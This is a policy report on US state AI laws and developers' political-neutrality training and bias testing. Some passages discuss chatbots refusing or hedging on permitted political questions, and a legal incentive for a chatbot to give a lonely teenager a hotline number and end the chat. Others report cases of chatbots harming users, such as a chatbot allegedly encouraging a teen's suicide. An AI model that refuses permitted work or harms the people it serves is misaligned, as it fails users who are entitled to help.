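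- The prompt asked for a judgment, not a fact. One person might give the most weight to the embassy, and another to a president's public remarks or to the number of attacks on Jews during his term.
- A state attorney general cannot take away the federal safe harbor, which Congress created. It is also unclear whether the protection covers text that a company's own chatbot writes.
- Bailey did not write to xAI, although Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler". Platformer, a technology newsletter, contrasted this with Bailey's stated concern about antisemitism.

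Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* also argues that the letters were probably unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurance companies to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association because of its views on guns. The justices ruled unanimously that officials may not use regulatory threats to punish or suppress speech. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied the same reasoning to Missouri, saying that Bailey could enforce consumer law but could not use the threat of enforcement to change how chatbots talk about Trump.

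In announcing the letters, Bailey called for action against a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President", which sounds more like an attempt to change an opinion than to correct an advertisement. Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue.

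A narrower version of Bailey's theory could be sound. If a company promised neutrality and secretly trained its chatbot to rate one party's politicians lower, customers would have reason to complain. But a single ranking does not show that a company did this, because a model can pick up such an opinion from its training data without instructions from its developer. This is presumably why Bailey's letters requested internal documents, but they asked for "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input, which could cover almost everything a developer had written about training.

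Such a demand can burden a company even if the state never wins a case. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that officials can use embarrassing internal messages to shame a company into changing its policies. Companies may also prefer to appease officials even when their claim is weak. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked about the letters.

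Platformer notes that social media companies made concessions after similar complaints, as when Meta stopped fact-checking political speech. Meta may have had other reasons for that decision, so the example does not prove that pressure works.

Bailey left office later in 2025. Neither he nor his successor, Catherine Hanaway, appears to have sued any of the four companies over the rankings, and none of the companies appears to have announced a change in response.

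Even so, this kind of demand could influence a national model more than Idaho's bill could have. Missouri has a little under 2% of the country's population, so a developer would not make its product seriously worse everywhere to keep that market. But making its chatbot decline to rank presidents would cost it almost nothing. In a hypothetical case, declining such questions nationwide might cost a developer $100,000 a year in lost business, while answering the state's demand for documents would cost $1 million in legal fees. The developer would then save money by declining, if that ended the inquiry.

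A series of such requests could produce a common-denominator model through many small changes. One attorney general might complain about presidents, another about abortion and a third about policing, and each time the developer might find it cheaper to make the model say less. The developer could instead stop advertising its chatbot as neutral, or explain prominently that its rankings are opinions. Either step would weaken a claim of deception without changing any answers.

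### One hiring assistant in Texas and Illinois

Texas's rule on intent may seem to conflict with a law like Illinois's, which prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A worked example with invented figures shows how far one product can satisfy both.

A developer sells a hiring assistant to a company with warehouses in Dallas and Chicago. The assistant is a language model that reads résumés and recommends people for interviews. It gives credit for having played team sports, which it treats as a sign of stamina. From 500 male and 500 female applicants, it recommends 200 men (40%) and 130 women (26%). The women's rate is 65% of the men's, below the 80% that federal agencies treat as a warning sign.

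The developer then compares the assistant's scores with later job performance and finds that playing team sports does not predict who does the work well. It can now choose among three designs:

| Design | Texas act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the credit for sports | Legal, unless someone meant to exclude women | Probably illegal, because the credit has a discriminatory effect and no good justification |
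| Ignore sports for every applicant | Legal | Probably legal |
| Keep the credit but lower the passing score for women | Illegal, because it treats applicants differently by sex | Illegal for the same reason |

Suppose that ignoring sports changes the recommendations to 175 men and 155 women. The women's rate rises to 89% of the men's, and every applicant faces the same standard. The developer can sell this version in both states. Every design that is legal in Illinois is also legal in Texas, so Illinois's mandate is stricter.

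The developer would gain little from keeping the original version for Texas. The Texas act might allow it, but women in Dallas could still bring a disparate impact claim under federal employment law. Their lawyers would ask why the company had corrected the assistant in Chicago but not in Dallas. One national product that follows the stricter rule is cheaper and carries less legal risk.

It also does not require the developer to retrain the underlying model. The employer can remove references to sports from résumés before the model reads them, or instruct the model to ignore them. It should then repeat the test, since the model might respond to related clues, such as a sports scholarship. The test results can help the employer show in Illinois that it looked for a discriminatory effect, and in Texas that it had a reason for the change unrelated to favoring women.

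The duties would contradict each other if Texas treated the correction itself as discrimination. That could happen if a court accepted a broad version of the Justice Department's argument against Colorado and ruled that a company discriminates intentionally whenever it changes a system because of a gap between men and women. The developer noticed the sports credit only because of such a gap, so removing it would become illegal in Texas. Keeping it would still be illegal in Illinois, so the developer could not legally sell any version of the assistant in both states.

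The Texas act does not go that far, because it prohibits an intent to discriminate "unlawfully", and dropping a useless criterion for everyone is not normally unlawful. Idaho's bill could have caused more trouble if an Idaho state agency had wanted the same assistant. The developer's test report would have discussed disparate impact, a concept the bill disfavored. Calling the test a "consistency test" might not have helped, because the bill covered how vendors developed their models as well as how they described them.

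## Companion chatbot laws in twelve states

Republican and Democratic states disagree about bias and neutrality in AI, but they have passed similar laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. By September 2026, twelve states had passed such laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Republicans lead four of these states (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska), and Democrats lead the other eight (California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington).

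Lawmakers acted after several teenagers died. Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued its developer. The parents of Adam Raine, 16, allege that ChatGPT told him to end his life.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), by two lawyers who advise AI companies, calls the laws "more alike than they are different". The table gives the lightest and the strictest rule on each subject.

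| Subject | Lightest rule | Strictest rule | Can one design satisfy all twelve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about feelings (Hawaii) | Most public chatbots that simulate conversation (Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska) | Yes, if the company treats every public chatbot as covered |
| Regular reminders that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours, for minors only (California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon) | Hourly for minors and every three hours for adults (Connecticut, Washington) | Yes, because the rules are nested |
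| Suicide and self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Also follow up repeated warning signs and cover other dangers | Yes, by combining the states' lists |
| Content for minors | No special limits (New York, Rhode Island) | A long list of banned content and manipulation (Connecticut) | Probably, though some terms are vague |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only (Connecticut, Hawaii) | Private lawsuits (California, Oregon, Washington) | Does not depend on design |

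Eichen and Leong consider coverage the most important difference. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers systems that can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fit that description even if its developer never marketed it as a companion.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as a companion only if it remembers past sessions, sustains a dialogue about personal matters, and asks unprompted emotional questions. A developer might avoid Hawaii's law by instructing its chatbot never to ask such questions. This would not help in Colorado, where the law covers even chatbots that form no relationship with anyone.

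All twelve laws put the duties on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Hawaii and Connecticut also expressly protect a developer whose model another company uses to build a companion. If a startup builds a companion app on Anthropic's model, the startup has to add the reminders and crisis referrals. OpenAI, by contrast, both develops and operates ChatGPT.

### Reminders, crisis referrals and age

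The reminder rules are the clearest case of nested mandates. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Georgia among the states that require a reminder every three hours for all users, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* says that Georgia, like Connecticut and Washington, requires hourly reminders for minors. Hawaii lets operators show minors either a permanent label or an hourly reminder. California's reminder must suggest a break, which a label saying "AI" does not do.

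A chatbot could satisfy all these rules by telling every user at the start that it is AI, repeating this to adults every three hours, and reminding minors every hour that it is AI and that they should take a break. The operator would not need to know which state a user was in and could add the reminders to the app without retraining the model.

All twelve states require a protocol for referring suicidal users to help. MultiState reports that Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, while Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response when warning signs are severe or keep returning. One protocol can cover all these requirements, but its quality is harder to judge. For example, Connecticut requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting a crisis, but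 the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not define them.

States also differ on how an operator should determine whether a user is a minor. California's rules for minors apply when the operator knows a user's age. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026) explains. Georgia requires age checks in some circumstances. Hawaii's legislature wrote that regulation should avoid making companies collect identity documents.

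These positions are still compatible, because an operator can estimate age from how someone uses an account without asking for documents. They would conflict if one state required an identity check and another prohibited it. An operator could also apply the rules for minors to everyone, but adults would lose features they are legally free to use, and the operator would still have to estimate ages in Colorado.

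### What chatbots may not say to minors

Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. California requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Hawaii's law also covers sexual comments about the user's body, and it bans rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing.

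The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has the longest list of rules. It covers romantic interaction, encouragement of disordered eating or unlawful drug use, and several ways of keeping a child in conversation, such as excessive praise or pretending to be lonely when the child wants to leave. Most of these rules concern the model's manner, so they affect its character more than a reminder does. A developer can still limit the effect by using a separate system prompt for minors.

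Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut's rule as a ban on any companion that could foreseeably engage in the listed behavior with a minor. The signed act is more lenient and requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", so national practice helps determine what Connecticut requires. If the largest developers all adopt a new safeguard, a company without it may fall below the standard without any change in the law.

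None of the rules for minors in the California, Hawaii and Connecticut acts mentions gender identity, sexual orientation, abortion or religion, and the published comparisons of all twelve laws list no such category. California and Hawaii take their definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal statute on child sexual exploitation. That definition covers sexual acts and lewd display, so a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old what "transgender" means does not violate either state's rule on such conduct.

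Connecticut's act comes closest to addressing a disputed question. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that he is gay and asks whether to tell his parents. One clause prohibits encouraging minors to keep information from their parents, but only as a manipulative technique to prolong their use of the chatbot. Another prohibits discouraging minors from seeking help from "an appropriate adult". Under both clauses, a chatbot could tell him that the decision is his and suggest that he talk to an adult he trusts. If another state required chatbots to send such children to their parents, the same answer might break that state's law.

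Connecticut's rules could also make a model too cautious. The act requires operators to refer users in crisis to help, but it mostly bars general companion chatbots from offering minors "mental health services", a term that includes counseling and crisis intervention. An operator worried about breaking this rule might have its chatbot give a lonely teenager a hotline number and end the conversation. Legislators probably did not intend this, but it is the legally safest response for the company.

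### Lawsuits and penalties

California lets an injured user sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits, with the same $1,000 figure in Oregon. Connecticut and Hawaii leave enforcement to the state.

Suppose a software error causes 50,000 minors in California to miss one break reminder each. The operator could face claims of $50 million, at $1,000 per minor, although each user would have to show an injury. In Connecticut, the attorney general would decide whether to act. A company therefore has more reason to design its product around California's law than Connecticut's, even where Connecticut's rules are stricter.

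### What developers changed

The largest developers have mostly changed their products for the whole country. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued and two weeks before California's governor signed SB 243. In January 2026 it announced age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or romantic role play. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access with a selfie check. OpenAI planned a later start in the European Union because of local requirements but announced no separate version for any American state.

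Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI both barred minors from their chatbots. Meta's ban covered only its AI characters, so teenagers could still use its general assistant. Both companies restricted access by age, whereas Pornhub blocked whole states over age-check requirements.

In Hawaii, a Google representative supported the bill but said that Gemini already had content safeguards and suicide protocols, according to Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026). The bill would require few changes to how Gemini behaved.

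According to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, said a state as large as California could set standards with effects nationwide. The national safeguards are consistent with that claim but do not prove it, because the companies were also facing lawsuits. Kentucky is not among the twelve states, yet its Republican attorney general sued Character.AI under other laws. A company that protected teenagers only in states with a chatbot law would still be exposed to such lawsuits in all the others.

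State-specific versions would also save these companies little. Reminders and referrals are cheap, and a developer that already separates adults from minors would gain almost nothing by turning the protections off in Ohio. If a teenager there came to harm, the developer would have to explain why it had done so.

### Google and the wording of the bills

Some of the laws resemble each other because the same people and companies worked on them. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely followed a law Oregon had just passed. They differed from Oregon's law in three ways:

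- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have spared companies such as Google and Meta.
- They limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive bills left enforcement to the attorney general.
- They narrowly defined when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. It is less clear whether Google wrote any of the bills. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project alleges in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that Google's lobbyists wrote Colorado's. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google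 and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

Critics call the narrow definition of a known minor a loophole, because a company can strongly suspect that a user is a child and still avoid the extra duties. The Chamber of Progress objected to the provisions on privacy grounds, arguing that Hawaii's version could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users. Bagchi said that any method of verifying a user's age would invade privacy.

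Four of the six bills became law. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska's stalled, though Nebraska enacted a different chatbot bill. Hawaii's final act only partly matches the text Google had supported. It kept the narrow definition and ruled out private lawsuits, but it has no exemption for chatbots inside other services. Legislators also narrowed the bill from conversational AI in general to companions.

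The industry also disagreed on some provisions. NetChoice, the trade association that sued Texas over its social media law, opposed Hawaii's bill. But its *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026) called the disclosure rules, limits on sexual content for minors, and crisis protocols "thoughtful policy concepts".

Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) calls Colorado's law the strongest of its kind in the country, but Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after a chatbot sent the girl sexual content, fought the bill. The law requires operators to do more to estimate users' ages than most states do, but Montoya's allies objected that it would shield companies from liability.

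Legislators also share bill text. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes nine Democratic state lawmakers who exchange bill language and discuss industry pressure. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, started the group in 2025. A company that helps several states adopt the same text avoids building several versions of its product, and a legislator who borrows a tested bill saves drafting time. Similar laws are therefore weaker evidence of what voters want than if each state had written its own.

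### A patchwork or a consensus?

Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, sees growing agreement. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examines 276 state laws related to AI that passed or took effect between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 (12%), from 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers.

The 12% figure depends on a broad definition of an AI law. The 276 laws include 43 budget laws, some of which fund university courses or wildfire forecasting, and 82 laws on deepfakes, many of which punish the person who makes or shares the fake. Another budget law would lower the percentage without making any developer's work easier. The count of 33 laws is more useful, but it ends before most of the companion chatbot laws passed.

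*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 45 states and warns that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. Most bills fail, however. Engine says at least a dozen of the nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states became law. R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* reports that Adam Thierer predicted a "crazy-quilt of conflicting and confusing chatbot policies", but his prediction did not rest on a count.

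The twelve laws differ in many details, but no two appear to require opposite behavior from a chatbot. Thierer predicted that the rules would vary and conflict, and so far only the first has happened. Complying with several laws can still be expensive. California and Colorado require annual reports to different agencies starting in July 2027, and Hawaii requires one starting in January 2028. California and Hawaii require nearly the same information, including the number of crisis referrals in the previous year. A large developer can assign this work to its legal staff, but a five-person startup may have to hire a lawyer.

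Engine's most serious example is Tennessee. Engine reports that the state made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and that courts could order a developer to retrain a model. Such a law would directly affect the national model, and a developer could not comply by adding reminders or a state-specific system prompt. But neither Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, nor Tobey and colleagues include such a law in their lists of enacted chatbot legislation, so its final terms are in doubt.

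### The same text in frontier safety laws

States have copied one another more closely on the safety of the most powerful AI models, called frontier models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Engine reports that New York then amended its RAISE Act to align closely with California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

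The later laws add duties that are compatible with California's. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois adds outside audits from 2028. A developer can follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere.

The whistleblower rules for frontier developers in Connecticut's online safety act also use California's thresholds, including more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and annual revenue above $500 million for a "large" developer. A company therefore does not have to work out whether it counts as large under a different formula in each state.

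OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed Illinois's, describing the process as a kind of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. As with car exhaust standards, this one spread partly because other legislatures copied it. Copying was easier because these laws regulate testing, reporting and security, so a legislature can adopt California's definition of a catastrophe without accepting that state's views on race, religion or sex.

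## Training one model to be politically neutral

No state has a binding definition of political neutrality, so developers have written their own. OpenAI and Anthropic each train their models to meet a single definition and give users in every state the same default behavior.

### Why no answer is neutral to everyone

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no model can fully achieve it, for several reasons:

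- Moderate views are political views too. If one party wants a 20% tax and another a 30% tax, a model that recommends 25% has proposed a third policy.
- Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. A chatbot that won't discuss complaints about an existing law makes it slightly easier for the law to survive.
- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject.
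- Nobody can fully verify neutrality. The effects of an answer on public opinion are uncertain, and outsiders can't be sure what a developer intended.

A legislature that wants neutral models therefore faces the same choice between effects and intent as one that wants to prevent discrimination.

Training a neutral model is technically difficult too, because models learn from text and ratings that reflect people's biases. Their answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user or to an attorney general who tries one prompt.

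These arguments are a good reason not to require perfect neutrality by law, but some models are still more biased than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A model that writes essays for both sides of the abortion debate is more neutral than one that writes for only one side.

More neutrality isn't always better. Fisher and colleagues note that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. Giving both sides equal space can also spread misinformation if one side's sources are less reliable.

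### Eight ways to come close

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. The table applies each to a question from their paper: "What percentage of the overall budget should we allocate to K-12 education?" The avoidance answer also comes from the paper, but the other examples are invented.

| Technique | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that question." | The user learns nothing |
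| Avoidance | "K-12 education serves students between the ages of 5 and 18." | The answer is confusing and of little use |
| Reasonable pluralism (giving all reasonable views) | The case for spending more, the case for spending less, and what each side says about results | The answer is long, and weak arguments may look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | "I'd suggest 35%, but this reflects a preference for public services." | The label doesn't remove the bias |
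| Uniform neutrality | The same answer for everyone, whatever their politics or location | The answer ignores personal circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | A lower figure for a user who favors small government, and a higher one for a user who favors public services | The model reinforces what users already think |
| System transparency | An answer of 35%, plus a public report that the model tends to favor school spending | A warning may not stop the model from influencing people |
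| Neutrality through diversity | 25% from one company's model and 40% from another's | Few users will compare several models |

Readers may see a political position even in a plain statement of fact. If the model replies that schools now receive 30% of the budget, a reader may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

A developer can use different techniques for different questions. Someone who asks where to vote needs a direct answer, while someone who asks about school spending may want several views. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a harder case. The developer first has to decide whether this is a settled factual question or a political dispute, and that decision may anger one side.

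### How developers train for neutrality

Training starts with written guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document, describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to it. The Spec makes objectivity a default that users and business customers can override only with an explicit instruction.

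The Spec also includes short examples that pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, while the unacceptable one begins with ethical questions the user didn't ask. Examples like this help people and models apply a general rule to a difficult request.

The next steps are grading and reinforcement. Suppose a model writes two answers to the question about school budgets. One recommends 40%, and the other explains the main arguments and leaves the choice to the user. A grader, which can be another model, compares the answers with the guidelines and gives the second a higher score. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the second more likely.

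Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of traits, a method it calls character training. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes traits the company has used since early 2024. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the importance of traditional values alongside more progressive views.

Anthropic repeats its main rules in the system prompt for Claude.ai, its public chatbot. It says the prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow these political standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values.

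OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. If a state demanded slanted answers and OpenAI complied through a hidden system message, it would break that promise.

Training doesn't always work as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, warn that training a model to avoid some kinds of content can introduce new bias. For instance, if graders were stricter about insults to one party's voters than to the other's, the model could learn to protect only that party's voters.

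### OpenAI's test

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative prompt includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". The neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

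OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

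GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. OpenAI's older models had worst-case scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Neutral prompts produced little bias and charged prompts produced a moderate amount, with charged liberal prompts having the strongest effect. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero, so a score slightly above zero isn't clear evidence of a problem.

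OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is small partly because most conversations are not about politics. If 1% of answers were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political answers were biased.

The test excluded answers that relied on web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The test's five categories mostly concern how a model talks, such as whether it expresses opinions or echoes a user's anger. A model could score well in all five and still get facts wrong, so the test covers little of the "truth-seeking" that the federal purchasing order requires.

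OpenAI's researchers said the public probably perceives more bias than their tests find, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). An average score also wouldn't have resolved Missouri's complaint, which was about a single ranking.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic measures whether a model gives equally good help to opposing sides. Its November 2025 test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay supporting a policy and a request for one opposing it. Other pairs involve stories, jokes or analysis of evidence. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it fails on that pair.

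In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The grader separately checks each answer for refusals and for acknowledgment of opposing views.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
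|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less certain because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It also used a Claude model as the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, but the graders would often have agreed by chance because most pairs were even-handed. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

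The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked those pairs as uneven because that answer didn't do what the user asked. Whether a bland answer counts as neutral can thus depend on the grader, and a developer that trained with a lenient one could end up rewarding its model for saying less.

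The test also has gaps. It covers mainly American politics, evaluates one answer at a time and gives every topic equal weight. It compares the quality of the help given to each side, so a model could score well by writing equally good essays for and against gun control and still favor one side whenever a user made it choose.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic has continued to publish scores, reporting 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026). It has also asked three outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Future of Free Speech, to review how Claude handles political conversations and free expression.

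In September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny political stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user. With the Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent Claude models.

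OpenAI published a broader set of tests for the Model Spec in March 2026. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, repeats the aim of keeping ChatGPT politically neutral and refers readers to the 2025 bias test, but gives no new scores.

Google, Meta and xAI appear to have published less detail about how they test for political bias. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Anthropic later measured a 9% refusal rate for a Llama 4 model. The companies used different prompts, so both figures could be right, but a state official who saw only one could easily be misled.

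### What users and outside auditors found

Users may disagree with a developer about what counts as neutral. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors had people judge models' answers. Participants overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models that way, although Republicans saw a stronger slant.

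The study came out in May 2025, before GPT-5. It measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. Still, if Democrats also see a left-leaning slant, Republican hostility to technology companies can't be the only reason for the complaint.

Hall and his coauthors also found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and that more users trusted the result. In the earlier formula, *q* is the share of revenue a developer loses wherever it offers a restricted model. If users trust balanced answers more, *q* may be close to zero for a rule that requires balance, and a developer would have little reason to limit the change to one state. However, people who say in a survey that they trust a model won't necessarily pay for it. Fisher and colleagues also point out that people like models that agree with them, so some customers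 would probably leave.

A 2026 audit by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, was much less favorable to developers than their own tests. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed only for bias or poor sources.

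An answer could fail the audit for citing a weak source, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were politically biased. But the audit covers a problem that OpenAI left out of its test and that Anthropic's paired prompts weren't designed to catch. People who ask about an election often need current information, and a model with a balanced tone can still mislead them through its sources.

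### Refusals and hedging

Fisher and colleagues tested how models from 2024 and early 2025 handled different kinds of political question. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions that called for an opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious of the four main models. It avoided 16.7% of the questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and gave several views on another 68.8%, although the researchers thought these questions deserved direct answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing a bias in about 21% of its answers to political opinion questions.

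These figures are approximate. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreed with human reviewers on 75% of a small sample. The researchers also decided which kind of answer was appropriate for each question.

Several developers have since tried to reduce refusals. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025 so that ChatGPT could discuss more controversial topics. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, though the company attributed some of the gain to changes in the rules. OpenAI also counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias in its political bias test, and it found few of them.

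In Anthropic's test without a system prompt, Mythos 5 refused 5.1% of political prompts and Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1%. The refusal rate on Claude.ai, which most ordinary users see, stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% in 2025, so part of the drop may reverse an earlier increase.

Hedging hasn't fallen in the same way. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Anthropic's measure counts caveats and statements of uncertainty as well as counterarguments, so a higher score could reflect either fuller answers or more hedged ones.

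### Why developers made these changes

Developers mostly explain their work on neutrality in terms of users. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that people come to ChatGPT to learn and should be able to make up their own minds. Anthropic says that it wants people across the political spectrum to trust Claude, and that a model that argues better for one side fails to respect its users' independence.

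Reporters have suggested a political motive. Edwards wrote that the timing of OpenAI's October 2025 test might not be a coincidence, since President Trump had signed the federal purchasing order in July. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI had also spent years trying to reduce conservatives' complaints of bias, according to *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT*.

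Anthropic and OpenAI started this work before the federal order. Anthropic was using political traits in training in early 2024, before Trump returned to office. OpenAI announced its new bias tests on July 15, 2025, about a week before he signed the order, and said it had already held feedback sessions for several months. The order may still have affected how quickly the companies finished their tests and how much they published. Both companies now publish the kind of documents that help a vendor satisfy the order.

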